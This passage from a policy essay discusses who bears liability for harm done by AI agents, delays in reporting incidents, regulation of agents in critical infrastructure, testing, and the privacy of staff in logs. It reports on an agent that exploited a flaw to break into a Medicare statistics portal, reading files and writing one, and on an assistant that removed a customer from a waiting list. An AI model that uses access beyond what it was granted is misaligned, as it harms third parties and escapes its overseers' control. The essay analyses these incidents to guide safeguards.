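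The Singapore group calls its findings exploratory and did not write its division of duties to settle lawsuits. Some duties overlap. Whoever controls the product is responsible for isolating the agent, which means the agent developer, or the model provider if it sells the whole product. Otherwise the deploying organisation and the cloud platform share that duty, and a judge would still have to decide how much each owes. At PocketOS, the vendor, the customer and the hosting company could each have prevented the loss, so even with a perfect list of duties, all three might have had to pay.

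Liability is harder to assign when the victim has no contract with any of the parties involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. That harm is too minor to justify a lawsuit, but an agent could do the same to a hospital's waiting list. The person removed would have none of the logs and wouldn't know whether the user's request, the vendor's software, the model or the booking system was at fault.

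The most workable rule for outsiders harmed by an agent seems to be that the deploying organisation compensates them first, then recovers the money from any supplier that neglected its own duty. The victim can usually identify the deploying organisation, which also holds the best evidence. For an assistant that a private person uses at home, the vendor would have to take the deploying organisation's place. However, a small deploying company might go bankrupt before it recovered anything, particularly if the vendor's contract caps the vendor's liability at a few months' fees. Insurance would help with the bankruptcy risk, and the law could address the caps by stopping suppliers from excluding liability for duties that only they can carry out.

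The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But it compensates only individuals, who may have a claim if a defective agent deletes their family photographs, for example, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A car-rental company that loses its bookings this way has to rely on its contracts or on national law.

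### How an agent got into the Medicare portal

Deciding who pays for damage requires that the victim know about it, and in the best-documented case so far, the victim didn't know for almost three months.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about spending under Australia's public health insurance. The agency Services Australia runs the site.

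The agent had only public access to that server, but it found a flaw that made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Unlike in the other incidents, there was no credential for Services Australia to narrow or revoke. The only access anyone had granted was the agent's internet connection, which OpenAI controlled. OpenAI later apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", in the plural, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts four government systems.

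The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics.

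Early accounts differed on whether the agent also wrote files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted on 24 September that investigators were still examining the claim and that OpenAI's published account didn't support it. But OpenAI had told Services Australia in an email two weeks earlier that the model had managed to "create and read back a small test file on the server". The agent therefore wrote at least one file, but it is still unclear whether it wrote any others.

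### Where the 83 days went

The usual dates are 18 June for the access, 11 August for OpenAI's discovery and 10 September for its notice to the government. The first two seem to be American dates and the last is Australian, so the often-quoted gap of 84 days is probably a day too long. In Australian time, the delays were as follows:

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the incident | 19 June | 12 August | 54 days |
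| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 29 days |
| Somebody reads the email | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia tells the national cyber agency | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister tells the public | 15 September | 24 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public and checks once a day. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Albanese objected to this as well as to the delay, which he called "way too long". OpenAI's choice was partly defensible, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a government website is supposed to write to a mailbox like this one. But OpenAI was also reporting an intrusion by its own agent, and a company with its resources could have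 telephoned.

OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. There are reasonable arguments for waiting. An incomplete report can lead a security team to investigate the wrong problem, and an early public announcement alerts attackers to an unfixed flaw. OpenAI had found the incident in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and if it had reported every odd-looking run, the important one might have been lost among hundreds of false alarms.

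For about a month, OpenAI had a record of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Services Australia also needed its own logs from June to investigate, and many organisations delete old logs after a few months. Hardly anyone now defends the 29-day delay, and OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologises for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

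A sensible rule would separate the private warning from the full report and the public announcement. The owner of the affected system would get a short warning within, say, 72 hours, even if it gave only the server's address, the date and the method. The full report could follow a month later, and the public announcement wait until the owner had fixed the flaw. European law already uses a similar sequence for a company's own incidents.

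But a deadline would not have shortened the longest delay, which was the time before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. A 72-hour limit would have applied only from that point, so Services Australia would have heard after 57 days instead of 83. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security argues in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) that if a leading AI company can't detect such an intrusion by its own agent in real time, organisations deploying agents should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. A reporting duty without a monitoring duty also creates a slightly perverse incentive not to monitor, since companies only have to report what they detect.

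The government also lost time. Its first request to OpenAI for details came on 22 September, 12 days after the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator knew. PM&C finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but aren't designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. If a law requires companies to report within hours, the government needs staff available to read the reports just as quickly.

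### What Australia plans to require

Albanese ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee. The review called both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

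On 10 November, Albanese announced a planned law for companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models. Its main duties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), are to allow independent evaluation of models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework. None of these duties is binding yet, and the government expects to introduce its AI legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

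It is unclear whether OpenAI broke any existing law. Several Australian experts have called for the company to be prosecuted. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether it had escaped charges because it had technically committed no offence. Computer crime laws generally require intent, which is hard to show when a company asked for a report on medical spending and its agent broke into a server to write it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, wants to prevent the argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

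The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the review recommends that reporting cover misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions. If that means every run in which a model misbehaves, the regulator will receive more reports than it can handle. A narrower trigger, such as unauthorised access to a system that belongs to someone else, would have covered the Medicare case and produced far fewer reports. Second, the law would apply only to frontier developers. If the web shop's own agent entered a supplier's server without authorisation, the shop would apparently have no duty to tell the supplier, although the supplier would need the warning just as much.

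### Should agents run critical infrastructure?

Australia's plan concerns the companies that build models. A separate question is whether the state should control which agents a power company or hospital may use. The state could forbid such agents, license them, require tests, or leave the decision to operators.

Most governments let operators decide what access agents get to critical systems, and give them advice. ASD's August notice is typical. In it, the agency advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, and organisations that provide online services to scan their software and authenticate their users. Operators know their systems better than any official, and they lose money when those systems stop. They can also tighten an agent's permissions the same day, whereas amending a regulation may take a year.

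Operators don't bear most of the loss when an agent causes an outage. Suppose an agent's mistake has a 10% chance per year of causing an outage that costs a power company €1 million and its customers €40 million. A safeguard that prevents the outage costs €500,000 a year. The company's expected saving is only €100,000 a year, so it won't buy the safeguard, although its customers would save an expected €4 million. Liability could correct this if customers were able to claim their losses and the company could pay them, but after a large blackout it often couldn't. This is the main reason for the state to get involved. Teleport's survey of the access that organisations give AI systems doesn't suggest that operators have been especially careful on their own.

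A ban is the simplest response. The joint guidance of the six cyber security agencies comes closest to one with its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but that advice is voluntary. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has made the narrower recommendation that organisations never let agents use administrator privileges. A ban would prevent an operator's own agent from opening the wrong valve, but it would not stop outside agents such as the Medicare agent. Services Australia had not deployed that agent and could have kept it out only by fixing the flaw.

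A ban could even make outside attacks more damaging, because defenders use agents too. The Singapore group reports that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. In October, Australian agencies had to take several government websites offline and patch them urgently after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. An operator with many times more patches to install and the same staff will fall behind. PM&C's review, though critical of OpenAI, recommends that government agencies use AI more in cyber defence.

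Under a licensing scheme, an agent could access critical systems only after an official had examined it. The main drawback is delay, because agents change often. Suppose a licence covers one agent with one model and takes six months to obtain, while the vendor releases a new model every three months. The operator would always be about two releases behind. Newer models often resist prompt injection better, so a hospital could have to keep running a more vulnerable version while it waited for a licence.

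The cost of examination also favours large vendors. If an assessment costs €300,000, a vendor with 3,000 customers pays €100 per customer and a vendor with 30 pays €10,000. After a few years there might be three licensed vendors left, and a flaw in one product would affect a third of the country's power companies at once. Governments could reduce this effect by paying for the assessments or accepting each other's results.

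The Cyberspace Administration of China has called for a central registration platform on which people can look up an agent's developer, deployment method, stated capabilities and compliance certificates. A regulator with such a list could warn every affected operator on the day somebody discovers a malicious component. But a list of which agents control which substations would also be very useful to an attacker, and it would go out of date as quickly as a company's own registry. It would make more sense to register each product that can change a critical system, rather than every running copy, and to keep the operators' names confidential.

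### What a required test should examine

Mandatory testing is more promising than a ban or a licence, but its value depends heavily on what the test is for. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess frontier models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the testers. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asks, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is fair because AI companies are hiring from the same small group of specialists.

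Testing an agent enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence also takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At 200 tickets a month, the web shop's infrastructure agent would need 12 and a half years to complete them. Simulated runs are faster but provide weaker evidence, because agents may behave differently in them. A test of the model alone doesn't cover the credentials that a particular water company has given it.

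Tests of the operator's controls avoid most of these problems. An inspector can ask the operator to send a forbidden request, such as a command to shut down a pump, with the agent's credential and see whether the server refuses. Other tests could include trying to delete a dummy backup and timing staff as they revoke the agent's access. Each test takes minutes or hours, and the results remain valid when the vendor changes the model, as long as the permissions and servers stay the same. A small vendor's agent can pass as easily as a large vendor's, because the test is of the operator's server.

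A state could reasonably require such tests for any agent that can change a critical system, and exempt agents that only read data or propose changes, if the data they read isn't sensitive. Defenders would need an emergency exception, so that an operator could use a new agent to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting and complete the tests within a week or so. Some risk would remain, because an agent whose job includes adjusting pumps can still adjust them badly. In those few cases, the operator also needs physical limits or a person's approval.

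### The privacy of staff

All these schemes rely on logs, which record what people do as well as what agents do. At 8,000 tool calls a month, the infrastructure agent produces 96,000 entries a year. Many will include the name of the employee it was acting for or the one who approved the action. A manager could use them to work out when Joe Marsh starts work, how long he spends on each approval, how often he refuses and what he typed to the agent at 11 p.m.

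Security teams have good reasons to record who instructs an agent and how long reviewers take to approve its actions. Without names, an investigator can't tell a careless instruction from a stolen session, and approval times are one of the few signs that a reviewer has stopped reading. But if the same figures are used in annual appraisals, employees will learn to produce good figures. They may wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve", or do risky jobs from their own accounts to keep the agent's log clean. Employees who feel watched are also less likely to report their own mistakes.

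Most of the conflict disappears if logs identify employees by code and the key is stored separately. Alerts and routine statistics work just as well with codes. After an incident, two people, one of them from outside the employee's management, can look up the name and record why. A law that makes operators keep logs should also forbid them to use those logs for staff appraisals, because an employer could easily withdraw a promise not to. Operators can delete the full conversations, which reveal the most about staff, after a few months unless they are needed for an investigation. That period should not be too short. In the Medicare case, an organisation that had deleted its June records by September would have had little left to investigate.
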